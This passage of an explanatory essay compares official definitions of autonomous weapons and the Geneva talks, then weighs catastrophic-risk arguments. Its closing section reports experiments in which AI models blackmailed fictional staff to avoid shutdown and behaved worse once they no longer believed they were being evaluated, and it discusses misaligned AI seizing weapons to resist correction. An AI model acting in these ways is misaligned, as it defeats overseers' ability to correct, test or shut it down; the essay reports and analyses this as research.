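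But CSIS also describes the result as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction. This much wider test could include a program that sorts intelligence reports for an analyst. The ICRC's definition excludes such decision-support tools.

### Similar definitions and opposed policies

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons outright. The Pentagon has a procedure for approving them. Yet the two organisations mean nearly the same thing by the term:

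| Question | ICRC | US Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a weapon autonomous? | It selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation | It can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| Must it use AI? | No | No |
| Is it still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it? | Yes | Yes, as a supervised type |
| What if it homes in on one target that a person chose? | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
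| May it target people? | No, the ICRC would ban this | Yes, if senior officials approve the weapon |
| May it defend a ship against missiles? | Yes, within limits | Yes, and a supervised weapon needs no special senior review |

The Pentagon allows an operator to select a formation as a whole, which the ICRC opposed in Geneva. This difference affects some munitions, but it does not explain why the ICRC seeks prohibitions and the Pentagon does not. They mainly disagree about what people should be allowed to do with weapons that both call autonomous.

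### The objection from defensive weapons

Critics object that the broad definition covers weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban, and their standard example is the ship's gun. The ICRC's own account of current practice supports their objection. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them.

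The usual reply is that a broad scope does not mean a broad ban. This is convincing for the ship's gun, which can meet all the limits the ICRC proposes when it fires at incoming missiles on the open sea and an officer can stop it.

American policy also supports the reply. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, or else break off or ask for more input. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval if they fire only at objects. The Pentagon has good reason to protect these defensive weapons, but it does so through an exemption and still classifies them as autonomous.

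But a gun that guards a fence by firing automatically at anyone who approaches is also defensive. Because it targets people, the ICRC would ban it and the American exemption would not cover it. A definition that left out all defensive weapons would leave out this gun as well as the one on the ship.

The reply is weaker for a system that protects a town from rockets. The ICRC's position paper calls for limiting autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. Read strictly, that would rule out the system where people most need it. Negotiators could solve this by writing a separate rule for weapons that intercept projectiles, or by applying the condition to the airspace where the interception happens, although debris may still fall on the town. A government that owns such a system has good reason to ask for the exact wording before it accepts the definition.

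The broad view makes a treaty harder to negotiate. The Pentagon can exempt its own weapons by itself, but in Geneva every party has to accept an exemption. A state that agrees to a broad definition before the exemptions are settled must trust the others to grant reasonable terms later. A broader definition also covers the weapons of more states, which gives more of them a reason to hold up the talks.

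A broad definition also makes the campaign harder to explain. A call to ban autonomous weapons is short and memorable, but opponents can take it literally and object that it would disarm ships.

They can also argue that new rules are unnecessary because navies have used such weapons for years. But the ICRC warns that armed forces are now loosening the limits on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons. Experience with supervised guns at sea is weak evidence about munitions that search for vehicles on roads civilians use.

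## The narrow view: only advanced or fully autonomous machines

Several governments dealt with the problem of the ship's gun by defining autonomous weapons to exclude weapons that armies already own. Some required an ability that no weapon had, such as learning in the field or understanding a commander's purpose. Others accepted a simpler description but asked for exceptions. India (2023) asked the chair of the Geneva talks to compile the definitions governments had proposed, and UNODA's *What are LAWS?* links to an overview from the same year.

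### Twelve official definitions

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares 12 official definitions from 2012 to 2020, ten from states and one each from the ICRC and NATO. Twelve is a slight overcount, because the Israeli entry is mainly a warning against talking about weapons that "decide" things.

Taddeo and Blanchard found four recurring features in the definitions: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of use. Only France and China emphasised learning. Some definitions treated a lack of human intervention as a lack of human control. Taddeo and Blanchard considered this a mistake, because a supervised weapon can fire by itself and still be under control. They thought the variety of definitions made agreement harder. By August 2020, 30 states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban on autonomous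 weapons without a shared understanding of what it would cover.

Their own definition covers an artificial agent that pursues a goal in a changing environment and can identify, select or attack a physical target without another agent's intervention. The agent "may also" be able to change its own rules. They criticised the American and ICRC definitions for not mentioning learning, but learning is optional in their own definition, so it does not affect which weapons are covered.

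### What learning would change

The best argument for a separate category is that a commander might not know what kind of target an advanced machine would attack. With an ordinary autonomous weapon, the commander at least knows this because somebody supplied the target profile, and the broad view takes that knowledge for granted. France argued in a 2016 paper, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, that a LAWS would probably teach itself, since programmers could not foresee every situation in a military operation. It could then select targets independently of the criteria they had given it, and France concluded that such a weapon would be unpredictable.

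Weapons that learn would also be harder to test. A state can test a fixed program in peacetime and use the same program in battle, but a weapon that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the one the testers approved. Taddeo and Blanchard take this point from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. On this argument, a gun that fires at fast-moving objects and a machine that changes its own criteria for identifying an enemy need different rules, and calling both "autonomous weapons" hides the difference.

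Supporters of the broad view can answer most of this argument by proposing extra rules for unpredictable weapons, as the ICRC does. Supporters of the narrow view could reply that the term "autonomous weapon" serves as a warning, which people will take less seriously if it also applies to equipment that navies have used for decades.

### The British test of understanding

The UK Ministry of Defence set a different threshold in *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on drones. The note defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", meaning the purpose behind an order. For example, if a commander ordered such a machine to guard a bridge so that refugees could cross, and the refugees headed for another bridge, the machine would follow them instead of staying at the first. The ministry expected such systems to be in effect self-aware and to understand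 a situation as well as a human. It acknowledged that this technology was not yet achievable.

The ministry classed anything less as only "automated". Even an aircraft that carried out its whole mission, from take-off to landing, without human intervention would be "fully automated" rather than autonomous. The ministry expected people to describe many complex systems as autonomous, but wanted them to count as automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

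The ministry reasoned that anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output. This overlooks how a weapon's surroundings help trigger it.

The UK Ministry of Defence used the definition again in 2017 in *JDP 0-30.2*, which stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The ministry added that such weapons did not exist and probably would not for many years, if ever. According to Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the commitment would have been very welcome if the definition had been less far-fetched. Because the definition covered only machines that understand the purpose of their actions, Britain could have fielded a drone that found and killed people by itself without breaking its commitment.

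A House of Lords committee found that Britain was out of step with its partners, who looked at whether a human intervened. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 credited pressure from parliament and campaigners, including itself, for the ministry's more flexible approach that year. Britain also adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system as one that pursues goals within set parameters, by a route that may be unpredictable. But Taddeo and Blanchard point out that Britain kept its own earlier definitions.

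The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a parliamentary committee. The ministry did not replace it with another official definition of autonomous weapons. In 2024 it justified this by arguing that definitions can lead to legal instruments that restrict weapons, and so put national defence at risk.

Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI was very unlikely ever to gain the understanding the British definition required. That now looks too confident, because AI agents can take a loosely worded goal and work out the steps themselves. According to a United Nations transcript, INHR, which runs expert dialogues on military AI, warned at the August 2026 session in Geneva that such agents could pursue objectives in ways the commander did not intend or authorise. The case for a separate category is therefore stronger than it was in 2011, but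 understanding is still a poor test. An inspector would struggle to establish whether a machine understands an order, and a drone can be dangerous without understanding anything.

### What "fully" autonomous means

France's 2016 paper described LAWS as "fully autonomous systems" that did not yet exist and would have no link to the military chain of command. In 2020 Germany defined them as weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". Taken literally, this definition leaves out every weapon that a person decides to use. Israel had argued in 2018 that weapons are always used by people, so humans decide and LAWS "are decided upon".

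In 2017, Norway used a more practical definition of "fully autonomous": weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator, except highly automatic ones that work within tight limits of time and space. A weapon could therefore meet Norway's definition and still fall far short of the French description.

France, Germany and Norway later made better use of the term "fully autonomous", to separate weapons they wanted banned from those they wanted regulated. In their 2022 *Working paper*, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden called on states to outlaw "fully autonomous" lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. For the regulated weapons, they wanted limits on area and duration, human approval for any substantial change to the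 mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon unless this was technically impossible.

Hardly any army would want a weapon completely outside its chain of command, so the banned category may well be empty. This matters less than it did under the British definition, because the proposal also restricts weapons it does not ban. If a commander sent a munition to hunt tanks for two hours, the munition would not be fully autonomous, but the commander would still have to limit where and how long it searched.

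### China's five characteristics

In April 2018 China listed five basic characteristics of LAWS. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), these became the characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and China suggested that states could work towards a legal ban on systems that have all five. A designer could therefore escape the ban by removing any one of them. Take a drone that hunts people across a city:

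| Characteristic | What China means by it | A change that would avoid the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | None, if the drone is still to kill people |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | An operator has to approve the route halfway through the flight |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | The drone accepts an abort signal, even if nobody ever sends one |
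| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | The drone attacks only adults |
| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Engineers freeze the software before launch |

With the last three changes, the drone would kill any adult it found in the city, run on fixed software and respond to an abort signal. Using it this way would plainly violate the law of war, but China's proposed ban would not cover the drone. The fifth characteristic alone would exclude most weapons that use AI, because developers usually train a neural network and then leave it unchanged.

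A weapon with all five characteristics would be useless to almost any army, because it would attack its owner's soldiers as readily as the enemy's and nobody could call it off. A ban on such weapons would not require any state to give up something it wanted, and it would add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China described its list as open to additions, but a sixth requirement would only make the category smaller.

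A single narrowing condition does not necessarily have this effect. The 2017 Dutch definition required that nobody could stop the attack after launch. This condition excludes a ship's gun with an officer ready to stop it, but it still covers a munition without a radio link, which is a practical weapon.

China's 2022 paper partly answers the objection, because China also wanted rules for "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Each country would choose its own measures. However, the munition without a radio link fits neither category if it runs on fixed software. Nobody can suspend it, so it is not "acceptable", but it also does not learn, so it lacks one of the five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon.

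The Chinese military had earlier used a much wider definition. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, the People's Liberation Army in 2011 described LAWS as weapons that use AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". On 13 April 2018 China's diplomats called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked about the proposal, the delegation replied that it did not support banning development or production. This does not prove bad faith, because a swarm that operators can recall lacks one of the five characteristics. China could therefore develop and even use one without contradicting its proposal,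 and critics object to the narrower definition because it allows this.

### Banning a weapon before anyone has it

Defenders of a narrow ban have a good precedent in the CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers, which China cited. Governments can easily accept a ban while they have nothing to lose, and it may still hold when the technology improves and they are more tempted to use it. If weapons that learn in battle become practical, states will find it easier to keep an existing ban than to negotiate a new one.

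But blinding lasers were weapons that an army could build and might well want. Progress in AI may make armies want weapons that learn, but it will not make them want weapons that kill at random and cannot be stopped. The precedent therefore supports a ban on weapons that learn beyond their makers' expectations, and gives no reason to limit the ban to those that are also indiscriminate and impossible to stop.

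### Emerging technologies and existing weapons

At the August 2026 session, China argued that the talks should not cover technologies that have existed for a long time, or conventional weapons that international law already regulates. The word "emerging" in the mandate gives this argument some support, although China tried to add "existing" in 2013.

However, "emerging" is a poor boundary for a lasting rule. A drone that recognises vehicles with a neural network was an emerging technology when the talks began in 2014. If it no longer counts as emerging once armies buy it, the rules won't cover it when it is used. Stop Killer Robots told the same session that reports of autonomous weapons being used and tested on the battlefield were increasing.

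The argument from existing law has a similar weakness. Mines have their own protocol, but most other autonomous weapons in service are subject only to the general rules on attacks and on weapons. Those rules also apply to future machines, so if they are sufficient for current weapons simply because they apply, they should be sufficient for future ones too. Russia accepts this conclusion. A government that wants to ban only advanced machines needs a better argument, for instance that long experience has shown how to use a particular existing weapon lawfully. This is plausible for the ship's gun, but much less so for a new loitering munition.

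The third argument is about stigma. Russia (2018) objected that defining LAWS by their ability to identify targets and order a strike would include highly automated systems already in service, and would imply that states wanted to take these functions away from machines, which in Russia's view sometimes perform them better than people. China warned in 2022 that general prohibitions or restrictions might undermine legitimate defence. In August 2026 Pakistan and France gave the usual answer, that a characterization does not itself prohibit anything.

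Russia gave weak evidence for its claim that existing automated weapons are selective enough to comply with the law. Its example compared guided and unguided bombs aimed at the same target, which a person had chosen. Better steering makes a bomb more accurate, but that is little evidence of how well a machine would choose targets for itself.

The Russian defence ministry's working definition described an autonomous weapon system as unmanned equipment "that is not a munition" and that performs military and support tasks by remote control, autonomously or both. Oddly, this could include a remote-controlled supply vehicle but exclude a munition that selects which tanks to attack. Russia also opposed dividing the weapons into "good" and "bad" ones, a division close to the one China proposed four years later.

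### Narrowing by exception

By 2024, governments that wanted a narrow text were focusing on exceptions and individual words. That August, In den Bosch presented four versions of the characterization in one week. According to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024), an editorial for a campaign group that wants a treaty, most states seemed to find each version weaker than the last.

Israel warned in 2018 against "imaginary visions" of machines that create or activate themselves. In 2024 it wanted to keep the word "lethal" because it feared that including non-lethal force would extend the talks to policing. Austria replied that the use of such systems outside war was one of the biggest problems. In August 2026 Israel worried that the phrase "a set of potential targets" could cover weapons that merely attack targets a person has selected. It preferred to refer only to the characteristics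 of potential targets, according to the United Nations transcript.

India wanted a description narrow enough to focus on the main systems without leaving loopholes. It was particularly concerned about components. A camera or an image-recognition chip is not a weapon and may have more civilian than military uses, so India asked for a separate paragraph to protect peaceful research.

Turkey defended the exception for targets that people have determined. It also wanted weapons to keep enough autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. Armies need this ability, but jamming may also prevent the operator from calling off the weapon.

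Russia had changed its position considerably. In August 2026 it called subparagraph (a) an elegant balance and was ready to accept it with a small edit, although the paragraph as a whole defines LAWS by functions that Russia had rejected in 2018 as a basis for the definition. China's position had changed too. Its *Working paper* (2025) does not mention the five characteristics, and its delegation did not rely on them in the August debate. Besides its test of purpose, China asked the group to delete the first sentence of (a), because it thought the sentence might make ordinary missiles count as LAWS. In den Bosch warned that removing parts of the package would tear the text apart.

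### What survived in September 2026

Supporters of a narrow definition kept the word "lethal" in the name. They also won the requirement to identify a target, the exception for targets that people have determined, and the option to exclude more types of weapon later.

The group did not adopt the higher thresholds, so a LAWS does not have to learn, understand orders or operate completely outside human control. A weapon can be a LAWS even if someone can stop it. The group also rejected tests based on a weapon's purpose, and it did not exclude weapons just because armies already have them. France, which had described LAWS as future systems in 2016, supported the draft in August 2026 partly because it was broad and neutral about technology.

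China welcomed the consensus report the following week, according to another United Nations transcript. Only two of China's five characteristics, lethality and autonomy, have counterparts in the characterization, and both counterparts are weaker. A government that wants to exclude a particular air-defence gun simply because such guns have been in service for decades will have to persuade the other parties to use subparagraph (c).

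## Autonomous weapons as a catastrophic or existential risk

Governments that wanted a narrow definition of "autonomous weapon" were mostly trying to exclude their own weapons. Many writers on the dangers of advanced AI also use the term narrowly, but because they have a particular danger in mind. Some fear a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills tens of thousands of people. Others are concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if most people survived.

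### From quadcopters to drone armies

These writers started from a definition very close to the Red Cross's. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* in 2015. In it, AI researchers wrote that autonomous weapons "select and engage targets without human intervention". The letter, which more than 34,000 people have signed, gives the example of an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

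A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself meets this definition. But the signatories asked only for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover a defensive gun supervised by an officer. They mainly wanted to prevent an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, armed drones need no rare or expensive raw materials, so the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. Chemists and biologists had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their own field.

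The emphasis soon moved from autonomy to the number of weapons. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons comes from their "scalability", meaning that their owner can do more damage by having more of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point to Breaking Defense. He was more worried about "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction" than about robotic tanks, because a new American tank costs around $9 million and there are much cheaper ways to destroy a city.

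The best-known picture of such a weapon comes from *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in 2017. In the film, unknown attackers kill politicians and students with palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry small explosive charges. Russell (2022) recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he turned to the film after dozens of presentations and hundreds of media interviews had not been enough. He says he does not want to ban every military use of AI, since some uses, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial. Paul Scharre, a weapons analyst at CNAS, published a critique of the film. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark responded, and Scharre replied to them in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

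*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes lethal autonomous weapons as ones that can "identify, target, and kill without human intervention", which seems to leave out a gun that only fires at missiles. It calls these weapons a possible "on-ramp to catastrophes" such as accidental wars, rather than a catastrophe in themselves.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "fully autonomous weapons" for a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones. Powerful AI would control each drone locally, and an even more powerful AI would coordinate them across the world. He adds in a footnote that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and that fully autonomous ones "are coming, but not here today".

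Yet Hendrycks and his co-authors had written that armed forces probably first used "fully autonomous drones" in Libya in 2020. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists a June 2021 article by Russell, Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Tegmark titled *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned*. These statements conflict with Amodei's less than they seem to, because the earlier writers count a single drone that hunts by itself, while Amodei is thinking of an army.

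These descriptions rest on four arguments about how such weapons could lead to disaster, and each argument depends on a different property of the weapons.

### Mass killing by a few people

Russell's argument about weapons of mass destruction runs as follows:

1. Killing many people with guns, tanks or aircraft takes many people, because somebody has to operate each weapon.
2. Weapons that select their own targets need no operators during the attack.
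3. Such weapons can be small and cheap enough for a few people to obtain them in very large numbers.
4. Therefore a few people could kill on a scale that used to require an army.

Autonomy reduces the number of people needed for a large attack. Suppose an attacker wants to use 1,000 drones at once. If each drone needs a pilot, the attacker needs 1,000 pilots. Now suppose the drones fly themselves but a person must approve every target. If each drone finds one possible target an hour and an operator takes three minutes to check it, one operator can check 20 targets an hour, so the attacker needs 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 operators. If the drones also select their own targets, one person can launch them all, and no operators are needed after that.

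| How the drones work | Operators for 1,000 drones | Operators for 1 million drones |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies each one | 1,000 | 1 million |
| They fly themselves, and a person checks each target for three minutes | 50 | 50,000 |
| They fly themselves, and a person checks each target for ten seconds | 3 | About 2,800 |
| They fly themselves and select their own targets | 1, to launch them | 1, to launch them |

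Automatic flight removes most of the operators, but as long as people must check targets, the number needed still grows with the size of the swarm. A ten-second check is nearly as dangerous as no check. A rule that a person must approve every target would therefore limit the size of an attack only if each approval had to take some time.

The calculation also overstates what an attacker could do, because it leaves out the people needed to charge, load and transport the drones. If one person can prepare 50 drones, a swarm of 1,000 needs 20 people and a swarm of a million needs 20,000, unless machines do this work too.

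In this argument, the risk comes from combining autonomous targeting with scale. The drones need hardly any intelligence. One with a heat sensor and a fixed program could attack anyone it found, although better recognition would let an attacker choose victims by face, uniform or ethnic group. That ability might make an attack more tempting. A swarm could spare the buildings and anyone the attacker wanted to keep alive, whereas a nuclear bomb destroys the city and kills the attacker's friends along with everyone else.

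Sceptics doubt that a real attack would go as smoothly as the one in the film. Small drones have short ranges and batteries that soon run out. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any one time, and news of an attack would spread by phone within minutes. Defenders could also build their own drones. Russell told Popular Science that he expected people to develop countermeasures, perhaps electromagnetic weapons or clouds of counter-drones. Asked whether anything would work against swarms of millions, he said, "I feel like we don't want to find out." His answer is a reason for caution but does not refute the sceptics, who may be right that defences will improve as fast as the drones. But the obstacles they describe would do more to reduce the number of deaths than to prevent an attack. If 10,000 drones attacked a city and nine in ten failed, 1,000 people could still die.

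A better objection is that building hundreds of thousands of armed drones would take a factory and a large supply of parts. This counts against the possibility, raised by Breaking Defense, of terrorists building swarms in garages with 3D printers. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell responded to a related worry by saying that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons online, yet nobody mass-produces them because a treaty forbids it. He thought a treaty on these drones could likewise keep large quantities off the market. The comparison is fair, but it makes states and their suppliers the main concern, since a terrorist group would probably have to buy or steal a swarm built for an army.

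Extinction is much harder to argue for. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* identifies four conditions that would lead to autonomous weapons becoming a global catastrophic risk:

- Progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) is slow compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $1 each.
- Defences against drones develop more slowly than the drones.
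- Armed forces come to see swarms that can kill civilians as a strategic weapon.

A rough calculation explains the condition about price. If a drone costs $100, half of all drones fail, and delivery doubles the bill, each death costs $400, and killing eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion. At $1 a drone, the total is $32 billion, which many governments could afford. These figures understate the difficulty, since the last survivors would be hidden or scattered and much more expensive to find. The paper concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk, though they could contribute to one.

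The condition that general AI progresses slowly looks less likely to hold now than when the film came out. In January 2026 Amodei thought there was a very strong chance of AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner within a few years. If he is right, people who worry about extinction should focus less on how cheap drones are and more on what a very capable AI, or its owner, could do with an army of drones.

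### Wars that start or spread by accident

An autonomous weapon does not have to kill many people to cause a catastrophe. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a military equivalent, which they call a "flash war". Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Rival states automate their defences, because a side that waits for people to decide may react too late.
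2. Automated systems make mistakes, and nobody can reliably predict how two rival systems will react to each other.
3. Both systems can retaliate faster than people can step in.

One false alarm could therefore start a war, or widen a small one, before any government had decided to fight. If the states involved had nuclear weapons, especially if they had automated part of the decision to launch them, the result could be a global catastrophe.

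Engineers would find it hard to make autonomous weapons predictable. Commanders want to know what their own weapons will do, but they also have a reason to make them less predictable, because an enemy can exploit predictable behavior. If nobody can trace a swarm, the victim may also strike back at the wrong country. Russell and the drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn discussed the difficulty of attribution in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021).

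Networked command matters most for catastrophic risk, more than autonomy in targeting. In networked command, software connects sensors in one place to weapons in another and can order an attack immediately. Suppose such software could detect an attack and fire missiles at ten enemy bases whose coordinates officers had entered years before. Because people had chosen every target, the system might fall under the exception in paragraph 25 of the Geneva text and not be a LAWS, even though the software would determine whether a war began.

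Hendrycks and colleagues support their case with an incident from 26 September 1983. The Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If he had passed the warning on, a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely. The incident is strong evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of a gun that protects a ship from missiles. Waiting for a person to fire that gun could get the crew killed, and a mistaken burst would rarely start a war.

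People can also cause a nuclear crisis without automation. According to the same source, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The risk from automation should be compared with that record, not with a world in which human commanders always stay calm. Its particular danger is that it would deprive leaders of the days that Kennedy and the Soviet leadership had to find a way out.

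Governments may also start wars on purpose because they expect few of their own soldiers to die. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to attack another country. Remotely piloted drones do this too, but as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a government can use only as many as it has operators for, and an enemy can jam the radio link. Weapons that select their own targets could overcome both limits.

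Critics reply that leaders go to war mainly over national interests, and that a government may find it easier to back down if the first clash has destroyed only machines. They add that autonomous weapons could save many soldiers' lives. But even a very small effect on the risk of nuclear war could outweigh this benefit. Suppose that conventional wars kill 100,000 people a year, that the weapons would prevent a quarter of those deaths, or 750,000 over 30 years, and that a large nuclear war would kill four billion people. The weapons would cancel out their benefit if they raised the chance of that war over the 30 years by 0.02 percentage points, for example from 5 to 5.02 per cent. If they lowered the chance by as much, the expected number of lives saved would roughly double.

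Nobody can measure a change that small, so the calculation cannot show whether the weapons would do more good than harm. It does explain why people who believe the weapons make escalation even slightly more likely give little weight to the number of soldiers the weapons might save.

### An army that does not refuse orders

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that this check will disappear:

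1. Anyone who wants to seize power by force, or keep it by repression, needs the cooperation of many soldiers and police officers.
2. Some of them will refuse orders that are cruel or illegal enough.
3. A force of automated drones could do the same work, would obey, and would need only a handful of people to direct it.
4. Therefore a handful of people could take or keep power without anyone else's cooperation.

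Amodei calls this the problem of having too few "fingers on the button". To use the earlier figures for operators, a government that sends 1,000 remotely piloted drones against a crowd gives 1,000 pilots a chance to refuse. If people only approve targets, there may be just 50 people who can refuse, or three if they approve targets quickly. With fully autonomous drones, only the person who launches them can refuse.

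A dictatorship that relied on AI and autonomous drones could last a very long time, which is why some people count it as an existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues note that dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of the dictator. AI could give the regime more continuity, and its drones would have no reason to change sides.

Autonomous targeting makes this possible, but the danger comes from putting many weapons under central command. A ruler whose 10,000 soldiers each carried one autonomous munition would still need the soldiers, while a ruler with a single system that controlled 10,000 drones would not. The drones would also have to be numerous and capable enough to replace most of an army or a police force, so the argument depends on their number and, to some extent, their intelligence.

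Human refusal has never been a reliable safeguard, since many soldiers and police officers have fired on crowds when ordered to. This weakens the argument only a little, because a check that works some of the time is still worth keeping. Another objection is that an automated force would still depend on people to build, repair and supply it, who could go on strike. This holds as long as that work needs many people, but less so if AI and robots take over those jobs too.

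Amodei considers two further objections. The first is that nuclear weapons would deter a country from conquering others with drones. He replies that a very capable AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He adds that the attacker might gamble that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. The second objection is that countries could defend themselves with their own drones. He replies that they would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's, and that a country with a lead in AI might use it to build better AI and extend its lead.

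Both replies depend on his expectation that AI will far surpass human experts. If it doesn't, nuclear deterrence and ordinary air defences look much more reliable. But neither deterrence nor a balance of power between countries would protect people from their own government, and repression at home would require much less advanced technology than world conquest.

Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defended democracies' use of these weapons against foreign adversaries, citing the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example, but called for a ban on using them at home, including in law enforcement. Israel wanted to keep policing out of the Geneva talks, so a treaty negotiated there might do little about the use he fears most.

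Amodei also wants fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior officers. A court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority. An off switch is useful only if the government cannot disconnect it. Training would restore something like the soldier's ability to refuse orders, but a weapon that can refuse its commander has to determine whose orders are legitimate, and it may be wrong.

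### A misaligned AI that controls weapons

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The argument about such systems goes one step further than the argument about dictators, because no human being would be in charge of the drones:

1. Competition pushes armed forces to put advanced AI in control of large numbers of weapons.
2. Nobody can yet be sure that an advanced AI has the goals its makers intended.
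3. An AI with other goals could use the weapons to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.
4. Therefore giving advanced AI control of weapons could lead to humanity permanently losing control of its future.

Hendrycks and colleagues use hypothetical figures to defend the premise about competition. A military leader might estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control over superhuman AI weapons if they are given more autonomy, and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if the country holds back. If the leader believes defeat would end the nation, the gamble may look rational, even though people in every other country share the risk.

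Amodei supports the premise about goals with evidence from his own company, Anthropic. In a laboratory experiment, its model Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and models from other major developers often did the same. When Anthropic's researchers removed a test model's internal belief that it was being evaluated, the model behaved worse. An army that tested such a model before arming it could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. Amodei nevertheless rejects the claim that theory alone shows disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. He regards misalignment as a real risk that developers can reduce.

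The catastrophic or existential risk from autonomous weapons comes from intelligence and networked command. Some shipboard guns have selected their own targets for decades, and nobody expects them to escape human control. A fleet of remotely piloted drones, by contrast, could pose this risk if an AI broke into the network and took control from the pilots. A simple munition with no radio link would be safer in this respect because no AI could reach it after launch. But humanitarian lawyers worry most about this kind of weapon because nobody can call it back.

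One objection is that an AI able to overpower humanity would not need anyone to give it drones. It could use cyberattacks or biological weapons, or pay people to act for it. Amodei himself makes this point in reply to those who think an AI without a body would be harmless. He argues that such an AI could take over self-driving cars or design and build its own robots, and that it might not need a physical presence at all.

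If that is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would do little to stop the most capable AI, but it could still help against a less capable one. Under a ban, a less capable AI would have to build an army in secret, which would take time and risk discovery. Without a ban, it might already command an army and would need only to stop obeying orders. A ban would therefore help most if AI becomes untrustworthy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

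Supporters of a treaty also reply that negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would be practice for controlling advanced AI, because in both cases rival governments have to agree to hold back from something that each fears the others will build. An agreement on weapons would give diplomats experience and show that restraint is possible. Sceptics question whether the treaty banning anti-personnel mines taught anyone much about governing AI. The practice would probably be more useful if the leading military powers took part, since a treaty without them would teach diplomats little about persuading them to limit their most advanced AI.

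### Competition for attention

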